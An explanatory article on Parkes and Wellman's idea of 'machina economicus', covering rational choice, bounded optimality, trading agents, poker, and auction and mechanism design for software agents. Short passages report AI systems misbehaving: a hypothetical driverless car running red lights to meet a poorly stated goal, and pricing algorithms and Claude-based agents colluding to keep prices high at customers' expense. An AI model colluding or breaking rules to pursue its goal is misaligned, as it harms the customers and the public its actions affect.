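# Machina economicus: Parkes and Wellman on economic reasoning and artificial intelligence

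## What did Parkes and Wellman claim, and where did the idea come from?

*Machina economicus* is a name for an artificial agent that approximates *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, who always chooses the best available action given their preferences and beliefs. The computer scientists David Parkes, of Harvard University, and Michael Wellman, of the University of Michigan, gave it that name in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015), a review article in *Science*. Real people often fall short of this ideal. Parkes and Wellman argued that machines may come closer to it, and that rules of exchange economists devised for perfectly rational participants may therefore work better among machines than among people.

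Parkes and Wellman had both worked for years on problems that span economics and artificial intelligence. Wellman had built computational markets, in which programs allocate resources by buying and selling, and had studied trading agents, programs that bid on someone's behalf. Parkes worked on mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules of interaction so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome.

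### The rational agent of economic theory

To model a choice, an economist needs to know which actions are open to the agent, what the agent believes each action may lead to, and how it ranks the possible outcomes. Probabilities stand for the beliefs. A utility function stands for the preferences: it gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes more. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

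EU(a) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of action a, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities if the agent takes that action, and u(o₁) to u(oₙ) are their utilities. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a program has to sell its owner's used camera. A dealer offers $65 for certain. An auction would bring $100 or $36, with equal probability. If the owner cares only about the average sum of money, utility is the number of dollars, and the auction is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 36 = 68, so the program should choose the auction. Now suppose the owner dislikes risk, and the utility of a sum is its square root. The auction is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, while the dealer's offer is worth the square root of 65, about 8.06, so the program should sell to the dealer. Either choice can be rational, because the theory requires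 an action to fit the agent's beliefs and preferences but doesn't specify what those preferences should be.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its modern foundation in 1944. As Naudé (2023) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, they proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that the agent can compare any two options. Another is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Because the agent only has to behave "as if" it were maximising, a machine can fit the model without having a utility function written anywhere inside it, and an observer can test the fit from its choices alone.

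People violate the theory in repeatable ways. In a well-known example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For someone who simply wants to win, the first choice makes sense only if they think red is more likely than black, and the second only if they think black is more likely than red, so no single set of probabilities justifies both choices.

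When several rational agents interact, the best action for each depends on what the others do. Economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose two online shops use programs to set their prices either high or low. Each shop earns $10 an hour if both prices are high and $6 if both are low. If only one shop sets a low price, it earns $14 and the other earns $2. Both shops charging high prices is not an equilibrium, because either could gain $4 an hour by undercutting the other. Both charging low prices is an equilibrium, because a shop that raised its price alone would drop from $6 to $2. The shops then earn less than they would if both charged high prices, though their customers may benefit. A different set of rules could lead the same two rational programs to a different outcome.

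### The argument of the article

Parkes and Wellman start from the way AI researchers design agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. Researchers judge a design by how well the agent's actions serve its goals, given what it has perceived. Replacing goals with degrees of preference and perceptions with probabilities turns this into the economist's standard of rational choice. AI researchers are therefore trying to build the rational agent that economists only assume or, in the words of the abstract, "to construct a synthetic homo economicus".

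Suppose researchers build machines that are rational, or close enough that it is useful to think of them that way. If these machines trade with one another and with people, they form an economy, and somebody has to choose its rules. Economists have a large body of theory about which rules produce good results among rational participants, but it has never fit actual people well. Parkes and Wellman suggest that this theory "may prove more relevant for artificial agents than human agents", and that the rules that suit machines may be quite unlike those that suit us.

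Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs different evidence: that AI designers aim for rationality, that their machines behave rationally, and that rationality is a sound assumption for someone writing rules.

The thesis is hard to dispute as a statement about design goals, but rationality is a vaguer goal than it looks. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, agree that AI researchers generally want their agents to be as rational as possible, though they find no unified definition of rationality within the field. A rational machine can also behave badly if its owner states its goal poorly. In *The unintended consequences of rationality* (2015), an interview with Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, on the day the article came out, Parkes gave the example of a driverless car told to reach the city as quickly as possible. It might run red lights after weighing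 the chance of getting caught against the time saved.

Parkes and Wellman suppose that machines will be rational in order to ask what rules would then suit an economy of AIs, but they do not assert that machines will be. Parkes told Harvard Magazine, in *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning*, "We don't claim that AI will ever be perfectly rational." Some problems are too hard for any computer to solve exactly, and he added that AI may deviate from rationality in different ways than people do. His example of success in the Harvard SEAS interview was a program that, after decades of research, had effectively solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a restricted form of poker for two players. Naudé, an economist sympathetic to the thesis, thinks AI systems may resemble *homo economicus* more closely than *homo sapiens* does, but he confines the theory to "small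 worlds", narrow settings with well-defined choices. Ten years after the article, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey addressed to economists, still listed how AI agents might interact with humans and with each other among the open questions.

Rules designed for rational agents may still work when the agents are only approximately rational, provided their mistakes stay small in the situations the rules create. But even a very capable agent could go wrong under rules that require more calculation than it can finish. The case for rules made for machines therefore depends on the rules as well as the machines.

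### Why machines would need incentives at all

Parkes and Wellman report an objection to the whole project. Economists have to take people's interests as given, but engineers write their machines' goals, so they could design the system centrally, program each agent to do its part, and ignore incentives. For example, a company that owns every robot in a warehouse doesn't need to pay one robot to give way to another.

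They reply that many systems will contain agents with different owners who want different things. This case was familiar in AI research well before 2015. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, had set aside systems with a common goal to study machines "programmed by different entities to pursue differing goals". One of their examples is a pair of cars approaching a crossing. Each can tell from the other's lane where it is going, but the value of its passage is private information. A central planner who wanted to let the more urgent car through would have to ask both how urgent their trips were, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

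However, the reply limits the thesis to machines that act for separate parties, so the warehouse remains a matter of ordinary engineering. Wellman had conceded as much twenty years earlier, when he wrote that the argument for decentralisation is "less straightforward" for computers than for human societies, because computers communicate more directly and their designers have more control over how they fit together.

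### Where the idea came from

That concession appears in Wellman's 1995 position paper *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which contains much of the groundwork for the later article. Wellman wrote that an economic approach to anything rests on three premises.

The first is that the basic problem is allocating resources. A computer that does one thing uses time and attention that it could have used for another, so every computation is in effect a decision about resources. Wellman admitted that this was a tautology. The idea becomes useful when a designer states the resources and values explicitly, because only then can a program weigh one activity against another.

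Wellman's second premise is that it helps to model behaviour as rational. He drew on Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, who had proposed in 1982 that people interpret a machine's behaviour by attributing knowledge and goals to it. Newell's principle was that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Wellman thought this too crude because it doesn't settle the choice between an action that is likely to achieve a minor goal and one that has a slim chance of achieving a major goal. Expected utility handles such choices. But he kept Newell's underlying idea that rationality is coherence among what an agent knows, wants and does.

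Decentralisation is the remaining premise. Human thinking takes place in many small brains with poor connections between them, and economists study what happens when such separate decision-makers interact. Wellman saw computing moving the same way, towards "software agents" that act with some independence. He also made the practical argument that markets are the default when agents' designers have agreed on no other way for them to deal with each other, since human society already runs on markets. Wellman and Wurman (1998) later made the same point about robots and other artificial agents. In his own research, Wellman took the idea to an extreme by designing whole decision systems as competitive economies, and applied this approach to routing goods through a network, among other problems. Theorists of such economies look for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals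 demand in every market when each agent takes prices as given.

In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (1995), the economist Hal Varian, then at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that machines might fit the theory better than people do. He accepted the criticism that game theory, the mathematical study of strategic interaction, takes a "hyper-rational" view of human behaviour. But he wrote that hyper-rationality may be an appropriate model for software agents, which presumably have much better powers of computation than people. He credited the point to *Rules of Encounter*, a 1994 book by Rosenschein and Zlotkin.

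The two computer scientists gave a different reason for it in their 1996 paper. Game theorists define a strategy as a complete set of rules that a player adopts before the game and follows throughout. Hardly any human plays like that, but a computer does because it has been programmed in advance, so the idealised player is "quite appropriate for computers". This is a weaker claim than Varian's, because a program that follows foolish rules to the letter has a strategy in the full sense and can still play terribly. Harvard Magazine cites a 2011 case in which a price war between pricing programs on Amazon pushed the listed price of an out-of-print biology text about flies to $23 million.

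Varian himself showed that computing power does not protect an agent from a bad strategy. A selling agent might know the lowest price its owner will take, say $50, keep that figure secret, and accept any higher offer. A buyer willing to pay $90 could then start at zero and raise the offer a dollar at a time until the agent accepted $51. The agent would have calculated correctly, but the buyer would have exploited its strategy. Varian also warned that a buying agent must know a great deal about its owner, including the most they would pay, and that a seller who learned this figure could charge exactly that. His remedy for both problems was to choose rules under which an agent loses nothing by stating its true value.

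Others arrived at similar ideas separately. In a 2007 talk on the site Self-Aware Systems, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro asked why "rational Homo Economicus" should be the right model for a self-improving AI. He answered that such a system would find and remove its own irrationalities because they leave it worse off by its own standards. In a blog post, *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that economists' simplest models assume agents who live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes, so to a first approximation nobody can tell whether those agents are AIs or humans. He added that the models leave out machines' ability to copy themselves, save backups, run at varying speeds, and open their inner workings to inspection to prove that they are honest.

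### Daneke's criticism

Hanson's list suggests that an economics of machines would need new theory, and Parkes said something similar in 2015. He told Harvard SEAS that because perfect rationality is out of reach in many complex settings, "machina economicus may need its own economic theories" to describe how such agents behave and to design rules for them.

Gregory Daneke, an emeritus professor at Arizona State University's business school, reads the article very differently. In *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus* (2020), he calls *homo economicus* a "cookie person", cut out by economists who discard altruism, reciprocity and moral feeling as inconvenient. He thinks decades of evidence have discredited this figure and that AI now threatens to restore it. Economists could replace actual people and institutions with simple machine models, giving the old theory the authority of advanced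 technology. He would rather see AI serve complexity economics, a school that treats the economy as an evolving system, usually out of equilibrium, whose members have mixed motives and learn from one another. He recalls that AI first entered economics as a challenge to the orthodox theory.

Daneke charges that Parkes and Wellman "clearly believe that neither field needs significant modification". This is hard to reconcile with what they wrote. He quotes the opening of their abstract, on the synthetic *homo economicus*, but two sentences later they add the condition "Supposing that AI succeeds in this quest" and then raise the prospect of novel rules unlike those for people. Parkes's remark about separate theories also counts against Daneke's charge.

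Daneke's broader worry, about what economists might do with the idea, does not depend on that reading. He has a point, and Parkes and Wellman would have little reason to reject it. Even if expected utility described machines perfectly, it would describe people no better than before, so an economist who replaced human subjects with well-behaved software would learn about the software rather than about people.

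## How can a machine with limited computing power be modelled as rational?

Parkes and Wellman concede that no machine with finite computing resources can be perfectly rational. Working out the best action takes time, and the moment to act may pass while the machine is still calculating. A chess program could find the best move by examining every possible continuation, but it would run out of time and lose the game before it finished.

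Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, raised the same problem about people in the 1950s. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" for decision making by an agent with too little time, memory or computing power to always find the best action. Simon suggested that such agents "satisfice", meaning they search until they find an option that meets a preset standard and then stop. This describes much human behaviour but gives an engineer little guidance on how to build the best possible agent from a given computer.

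### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. The difference from perfect rationality lies in what the designer gets to choose. A perfectly rational agent follows the best rule f for turning observations into actions, out of all the rules there could be:

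f* = argmax V(f, E), over all rules f

Here E is the range of environments the agent may face, V is the expected utility of what happens there, and "argmax" means the choice that makes V largest. Nothing in this formula refers to a computer. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program l, out of those that its machine M can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

The second formula automatically includes the harm from delay, because V now measures what happens when the program runs on that machine, including any deadlines it misses.

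If the designer chooses the program in advance, the agent doesn't have to spend time during a decision working out which calculations are worth doing. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested something like the alternative in 1971, in which the agent works this out each time it has a decision to make. But that is also a calculation, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem.

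One of their examples is a machine that can read addresses on letters in three ways. A quick look takes 1 second and is worth 60 points on average, a careful look takes 3 seconds and is worth 80, and an exhaustive analysis takes 10 seconds and is worth 90. If each second deducts 5 points, the three are worth 55, 65 and 40, so the best program always takes the careful look. If each second deducts 15 points, the quick look is best, with 45. Russell and Subramanian proved the general rule for machines that run such procedures in sequence. When each unit of time carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus time penalty. The best program will still misread some letters that a slower one would read correctly.

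For harder tasks, nobody knows how to find the best program. In their chess example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, but the definition doesn't identify it. Some program is therefore certain to be boundedly optimal, but an engineer may be unable to tell whether a particular program is.

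### The bird and the worms

The first figure in Parkes and Wellman's article comes from an experiment that shows how much a machine's limits can matter to its design. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that looks for worms on a 3×3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three dead-end corridors, with one worm at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward to program into it is one point per worm.

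The bird plans its moves a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. If the worm is too far away for the bird to foresee eating it, all moves look equally good and the bird wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore tried adding a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location. For each planning depth, they searched for the mix of the two rewards that led the bird to eat the most worms.

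With no planning, both birds moved at random and did equally well. At planning depths between 0 and 8, the bird with the designed reward did better than the bird with the true one, and in some cases it did at least as well as a bird that had the true reward and planned two steps further. From depth 8 on, a bird could foresee a meal from anywhere on the grid, and the designed reward had no advantage.

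In a second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could see a worm only on its own square. It also kept no record of which corridors it had just checked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 |
| Designed reward | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded agent, which remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one every 116,000 steps, far less often than a bird moving at random. Sorg (2011), in his doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains that the first bird tended to get stuck exploring the same location over and over. With the designed reward, it ate one every 13 steps, although its model of the world was just as poor.

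The goal written into a limited agent need not be the goal that its behaviour best serves. Sorg cites a parallel from economics. Many people still fear a snake even when told it is harmless, and the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued that people evolved such fears because they are not good at telling snakes apart.

These are toy worlds, and the researchers built most of them to expose a particular weakness. They also found the good rewards by running many simulations, so the computing was still done, only earlier. But in another test, Sorg and colleagues penalised the bird for entering places where its predictions tended to fail, and a reward they had tuned for a grid with a dark room more than doubled the bird's intake on a different grid with a strong wind.

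### Reasoning effort as a choice

The bird's designers fixed its planning depth in advance. A more flexible machine could decide case by case whether to go on calculating, and AI researchers have had a formula for this since about 1990:

value of a computation = expected utility of the best action after it − expected utility of the best action now − cost of the computation

The program with a camera to sell, whose owner cares only about the average sum of money, can get $65 from a dealer, or $100 or $36 with equal probability at auction. Suppose $2 worth of computing would reveal which price the auction will bring. The program would then choose the auction if the price was $100 and the dealer if it was $36, for an average of $82.50. Without the computation, its best choice is the auction, which averages $68, so the computation adds $14.50 and costs $2, for a net gain of $12.50. If the dealer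 offered only $30, the program would choose the auction whatever it found out, and the computation would waste $2.

This has become a practical matter with reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. They write out their reasoning in tokens, or fragments of text, and each token takes time and costs money. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) places this use of computing in the tradition of Russell and Subramanian. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues built the formula into training. They had small models write several chains of reasoning for each question, scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the right answer, subtracted a penalty for each token, and trained the models on the chains that scored above average. One model with 8 billion parameters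 trained this way scored 63.5% on a set of benchmarks, using 146 tokens per answer. Training based only on whether the answer was correct gave 61.9% with 215 tokens.

It is less clear whether models economise on computation when they are not penalised for using tokens. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen models a puzzle in which two of up to 16 variables determine an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly checked one pair after another. With more, they shifted towards crossing out the pairs that a trial had ruled out. They shifted less, or not at all, when the logic of the puzzle made crossing out inefficient. Hu and colleagues conclude that models learn to use resources rationally without being rewarded for it. The shift is in the right direction, but the experiment did not establish that the models chose the method requiring the least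 computation at each size, and the size of the puzzle explained only a modest part of the variation.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a pattern that looks less economical. On a set of visual puzzles, people's successful attempts at a given puzzle lasted longer than their failed ones, which suggests that people often gave up when they were getting nowhere. The models wrote about twice as much, on average, when they ended up wrong as when they were right. A second task gave similar results, and a third gave mixed ones. The models' persistence may still make sense given their training. If correct answers earn a reward and extra tokens carry no penalty, giving up brings no benefit.

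Researchers disagree about whether the extra reasoning does harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links long reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems and traced the apparent decline in accuracy to a selection effect. They found that chains of reasoning still running late differ from those that have already finished, and that the chains that continue keep or improve their answers. They calculated that even a perfect stopping rule would add at most 1.8 percentage points of accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 for one with 7 billion.

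On that evidence, the waste is mainly of money, and it can be large. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running such models, and that higher effort often added little accuracy. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tested language models as traders and found no steady relationship between effort and returns after costs. A DeepSeek model did no better at maximum effort than with no reasoning at all. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, add that language models don't inherently know how much computation a task needs. So they trained models to predict how much a problem would need and skip it if it wasn't worth attempting, which raised scores when several problems had to share a tight computing budget.

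### Walverine and the hotel market

Designers can measure how well their own machine uses its resources, but an economist usually wants to predict what many machines will do together without knowing how each one works. Wellman's group at Michigan had this problem in 2002, when it entered a program called Walverine in the Trading Agent Competition, an annual tournament for programs that buy and sell.

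Eight programs act as travel agents in a 12-minute game. Each has eight clients with preferred dates, and assembles trips for them from flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets. Its score is the value of the trips to its clients minus what it spent. Two hotels each have 16 rooms a night, and every night at each hotel has its own auction. The 16 highest bids win rooms, all at the price of the lowest winning bid. Flight prices tend to rise, so it is better to buy flights immediately, but the first hotel auction doesn't close until the fourth minute. An agent therefore has to commit to dates before it knows what the rooms will cost. In a typical game in the final, the agent Walverine bought all 16 of its flights within the first four seconds.

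To predict room prices, Walverine computed a competitive equilibrium, in which prices balance supply and demand. Cheng, Leung and colleagues (2003), in *Walverine*, describe the method. The program starts from a guess at the prices and works out how many rooms the travellers would want on each night. It knows its own eight clients, and for the other 56 it calculates average demand from the rules of the game, which specify how likely each kind of client is. It then adjusts every price:

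new price = old price + α × (rooms demanded − 16)

The step size α shrinks as the process goes on. If α is 0.5, the price rises by 2 when travellers want 20 rooms and falls by 3 when they want only 10. Walverine repeated this 300 times, although most of the movement came in the first 30 rounds. An exact equilibrium may not exist in this game, partly because a traveller who needs two nights in a row will give up both if one becomes too expensive. Walverine therefore used approximate equilibrium prices.

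No rival reasoned this way. Most agents used the average price from earlier games as their prediction, and two used machine learning. Cheng and colleagues assumed that their rivals were ideal competitors because this was simple enough to compute with, although they wrote that rivals "patently do not" act that way.

Walverine predicted prices well. In *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2004) compared the agents' predictions with actual prices in the 60 games of the semifinals and final. They measured how far the predictions were from the true prices and how much a client lost through the errors. On both measures, Walverine was statistically tied with the best machine-learning predictor, which the team behind an agent called ATTac had trained on games from 2001, and significantly ahead of all the others. Walverine used no past hotel prices, though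 it did use average ticket prices from 2001.

Flight prices were a large part of the reason. When flights on a certain day are cheap, more people travel then and hotels fill up. Only the three best predictors took this into account. When Wellman and colleagues made Walverine ignore flight prices, its average loss per client rose from 38.0 to 47.9. The learning programs learned the relationship from data, while the equilibrium calculation derived it from the assumption that travellers look for good value.

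The study has clear limits. It tested only predictions made at the start of a game, before any hotel had quoted a price. Walverine's designers ran it, and they acknowledge that they devised the second measure with Walverine's way of using predictions in mind. Walverine also came only fifth of eight in the final, with 3,210 points. The winner, WhiteBear, scored 3,413 and made its opening predictions from historical averages. But WhiteBear earned 214 more points than Walverine from entertainment, more than the whole gap between them, and Walverine traded entertainment tickets using a separate, learned strategy that was not based on equilibrium.

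### Poker

In poker, researchers used equilibrium to decide how a program should play. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹³ distinct decision situations, even after merging those that differ only in the suits of the cards. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta essentially solved it with a program that played against itself and kept shifting towards the actions that would have done better. The computation took more than two months on about 4,800 processor cores. The resulting strategy is so close to equilibrium that even a perfect opponent would win, on average, only about a thousandth of the basic bet per hand. Programs beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker, a far larger game, in 2017 and at the six-player version in 2019. With six players, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed to avoid losing, so the evidence for the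 six-player program's strength is its results against professionals.

### Objections to the rational model

A programmer might find this approach roundabout, since anyone who has a program's code can run it and see what it does, mistakes included. The bird example supports this objection. Someone who read in the bird's code that it gets a reward for worms, and assumed that it pursues them sensibly, would be badly wrong about the second experiment, while running the code once would show the bird going hungry.

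However, the people who need the prediction often don't have the code. Walverine's designers couldn't inspect the seven other programs in the final. Cheng and colleagues also note that agents tend to improve dramatically during a tournament, so a model of how they played in an early round could soon be out of date. Anyone who writes the rules of a market before the traders exist has no programs to run. The rational model requires only the participants' goals and what they know. Direct simulation works better when the code is available and the situation is known.

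The disagreement about equilibrium is harder to settle. The argument for assuming equilibrium is that agents have a reason to change their behaviour as long as they could gain by it, and capable machines should find those gains. But finding an equilibrium is, in general, a very hard computational problem, and there may be several. Two cars at a crossing are in equilibrium if one waits while the other goes, but rationality alone doesn't determine which one waits. When bidding, Walverine assumed that the other agents took prices as given, but it allowed for the effect of its own bids on prices, so it did not treat its own game as being in equilibrium.

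Limits on computing can also change the equilibrium. Suppose the two online shops that earn $10 an hour each at high prices and $6 each at low prices play for exactly 100 hours. In the last hour, neither shop can lose future cooperation by undercutting, so both do it. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in hour 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour. For players with unlimited computing power, low prices throughout are the only equilibrium outcome. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that changes this result for programs with limited memory. In the simplest case, a program that can't count to 100 can't identify the last hour. More generally, if the programs' memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they cooperate nearly all the time. An economist who assumed perfect rationality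 would predict $6 an hour for each shop, when the two programs could be earning close to $10 each at their customers' expense.

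## Why might rules designed for rational agents suit machines better than people?

Mechanism design, Parkes's own field, is the study of which rules to choose, taking the participants' goals as given. This is difficult because the best outcome depends on what the participants want, which only they know, and each will report whatever serves it best.

### The second-price auction

Suppose a seller wants a camera to go to the bidder who values it most. If the seller collects sealed bids and sells to the highest bidder at the price it bid, each bidder tries to guess the other bids and offer only slightly more. Varian gives the example of a bidder who values an item at 2 and wrongly believes that its only rival values the item at ½. The bidder offers just over ½ and can lose to the rival, who actually values the item at 1.

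In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a program is bidding for an owner to whom the camera is worth $80. The owner's gain from three possible bids depends on the highest bid anyone else makes:

| Highest rival bid | Bid $70 | Bid $80 (true value) | Bid $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $75 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $85 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
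| $95 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bidding $80 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. A lower bid doesn't reduce the price, because the price is someone else's bid, but it can lose a camera that would have been a good buy. A higher bid only adds cases in which the owner pays more than the camera is worth. Varian writes the expected gain with two bidders as

Prob(b₁ > b₂) × (v₁ − b₂)

where v₁ is the bidder's value, b₁ its bid and b₂ the rival's bid. The bidder controls only the probability of winning. It wants that to be 1 when v₁ − b₂ is positive and 0 when it is negative, and bidding b₁ = v₁ achieves both.

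Economists call rules strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is optimal whatever the others do. A bidder under such rules doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do or assume that they are rational. Walverine, by contrast, had to estimate how seven other programs would affect hotel prices.

The method extends to several goods. Each bidder reports its value for every combination it might receive, a central program picks the allocation with the highest total value, and each bidder pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. Varian's example has three units of one good. The first bidder values successive units at 10, 8 and 5, and the second at 9, 7 and 6, so the best allocation gives two units to the first and one to the second. Without the first bidder, the second would have all three units,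 worth 22, instead of one, worth 9, so the first bidder pays 13. By the same reasoning, the second pays 5.

### Truthful reports from people and programs

The revelation principle allows designers to concentrate on truthful rules. If a set of rules produces an outcome when participants follow their best strategies, another set produces the same outcome when they report their preferences truthfully. To build the second set, the designer collects everyone's preferences and plays each participant's best strategy for them. A participant who lied would only cause the designer to play the wrong strategy on their behalf.

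People often misreport their preferences even when honesty is the best strategy. Parkes and Wellman point out that this happens in strategy-proof matching systems, which assign applicants to places using ranked lists. The economists Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer later found that applicants in one such system, for graduate psychology programmes in Israel, often ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding, although the funding came with no conditions. They may have thought that asking for money would hurt their chances.

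Parkes and Wellman expect a program to report truthfully when that is optimal. Its programmer needs to understand the proof that it is optimal only once. They also think programs could handle rules that are too complex for people. In a VCG auction of 20 different items, for example, a bidder might win any of 1,048,575 combinations. Nobody could put a price on each one, but a program with a good model of its owner's preferences could.

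However, limits on computing apply to whoever runs the market as well as to the agents in it. The central program has to find the best allocation given all those reports, which can be too hard for any computer to do exactly. If it uses an approximate solution with the same payment formula, bidders may gain by lying.

Some goals cannot be achieved even with unlimited computing power. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each have a private value for a good, and it is uncertain which is higher, no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless someone takes part unwillingly or an outsider contributes money. Suppose the camera is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer. Under VCG, the buyer would pay $40 and the seller would receive $60, so somebody else would have to supply the other $20. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure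 in the Age of AI*, surveys trading rules from floor traders to AI agents and concludes that such impossibility results persist through every change of technology. According to Aldridge, the main constraint on market design used to be traders' rationality and is now how much detail participants can report.

### A mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Parkes and Wellman also describe a rule that would let machines cooperate where rational agents ordinarily would not. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so two rational agents both defect and get 1 each.

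Now add a mediator, a program that either agent can authorise to act for it. If both authorise it, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one does, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf. The payoffs to the first agent are then:

| First agent's choice | Other authorises | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the mediator | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 0 |
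| Defect | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Authorising the mediator is never worse for an agent than cooperating or defecting on its own. If the other agent authorises the mediator, doing the same brings 4, while defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0, because the mediator would then defect for the other agent. If the other agent cooperates on its own, authorising and defecting both bring 6, more than cooperating does. If the other agent defects, authorising and defecting both bring 1, which is again more than cooperating. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since neither agent can improve on 1 while the other defects. But either agent could switch to the mediator without losing anything, and would gain 3 if the other did the same.

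The agents must be sure that the mediator will act as promised. Programs could check this by reading the mediator's code, and they might not need a mediator if they can read each other's code. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of a single round when programs can condition their choices on each other's source code. One such program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own.

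Such cooperation can harm outsiders. The two online shops could use a mediator to keep both prices high at their customers' expense. Pricing algorithms have learned to collude in simulations without a mediator, and the same survey cites evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. The AI company Anthropic also found collusion in experiments with groups of agents running on its Claude models (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026).

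### Search advertising

Search companies have already had to redesign one large market, the auctions for ad positions beside search results, because programs were bidding in it. In the early auctions, an advertiser paid its own bid for each click.

Suppose the top ad position brings 200 clicks and the second 100. Two advertisers value a click at $4 each, and the minimum bid is $2. Their programs outbid each other a cent at a time until the top position costs about $3 a click. It then earns an advertiser 200 × $1 = $200, and the second position at the minimum price earns the same, 100 × $2 = $200. One program drops its bid to $2, the other cuts its bid to $2.01, and the bidding war starts again. Prices never settled, and advertisers had to pay for software to keep up.

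Google adopted a second-price rule in 2002, and other search engines followed. Each advertiser now paid roughly the next bid below its own, so it gained nothing by lowering its bid to just above a rival's. Later the platforms began to bid on advertisers' behalf. An advertiser states a budget and a goal, and the platform's program sets the bids.

Neither redesign is strategy-proof, so an advertiser can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $10, its rivals bid $8 and $2, and each winner pays the next-highest bid. A truthful bid wins the top position and earns $400, from 200 clicks at a profit of $2 each. A bid of $5 wins the second position and earns $800, from 100 clicks at a profit of $8 each. With automated bidding, an advertiser may still gain by stating a smaller budget than it has. It must also trust a bidding program supplied by the company that profits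 from higher prices.

Google's search auction still followed a second-price pattern when a US federal court examined it in 2024, though the court found that Google had raised prices by adjusting the auction. Most of the display advertising industry, which fills space on other websites, returned to first-price auctions, and Google's exchange switched in 2019. Website owners had begun to offer the same space on several exchanges at once and compare the results, so an exchange that put forward only its second-highest bid could lose the sale even if it had the highest bidder. Buyers also had to trust that nobody had invented the second bid. Bidding programs now estimate how far to bid below what the space is worth to the buyer. They can evidently cope with rules that reward guesswork, which weakens the case that machine markets need rules that make truthful bidding the best strategy.

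### False names and fresh starts

Parkes and Wellman acknowledge that machines also create problems for designers, such as a single agent bidding under several names. This doesn't help the agent in a second-price auction for one item, because an extra bid can only raise the price, but it can be very profitable in a VCG auction of several items.

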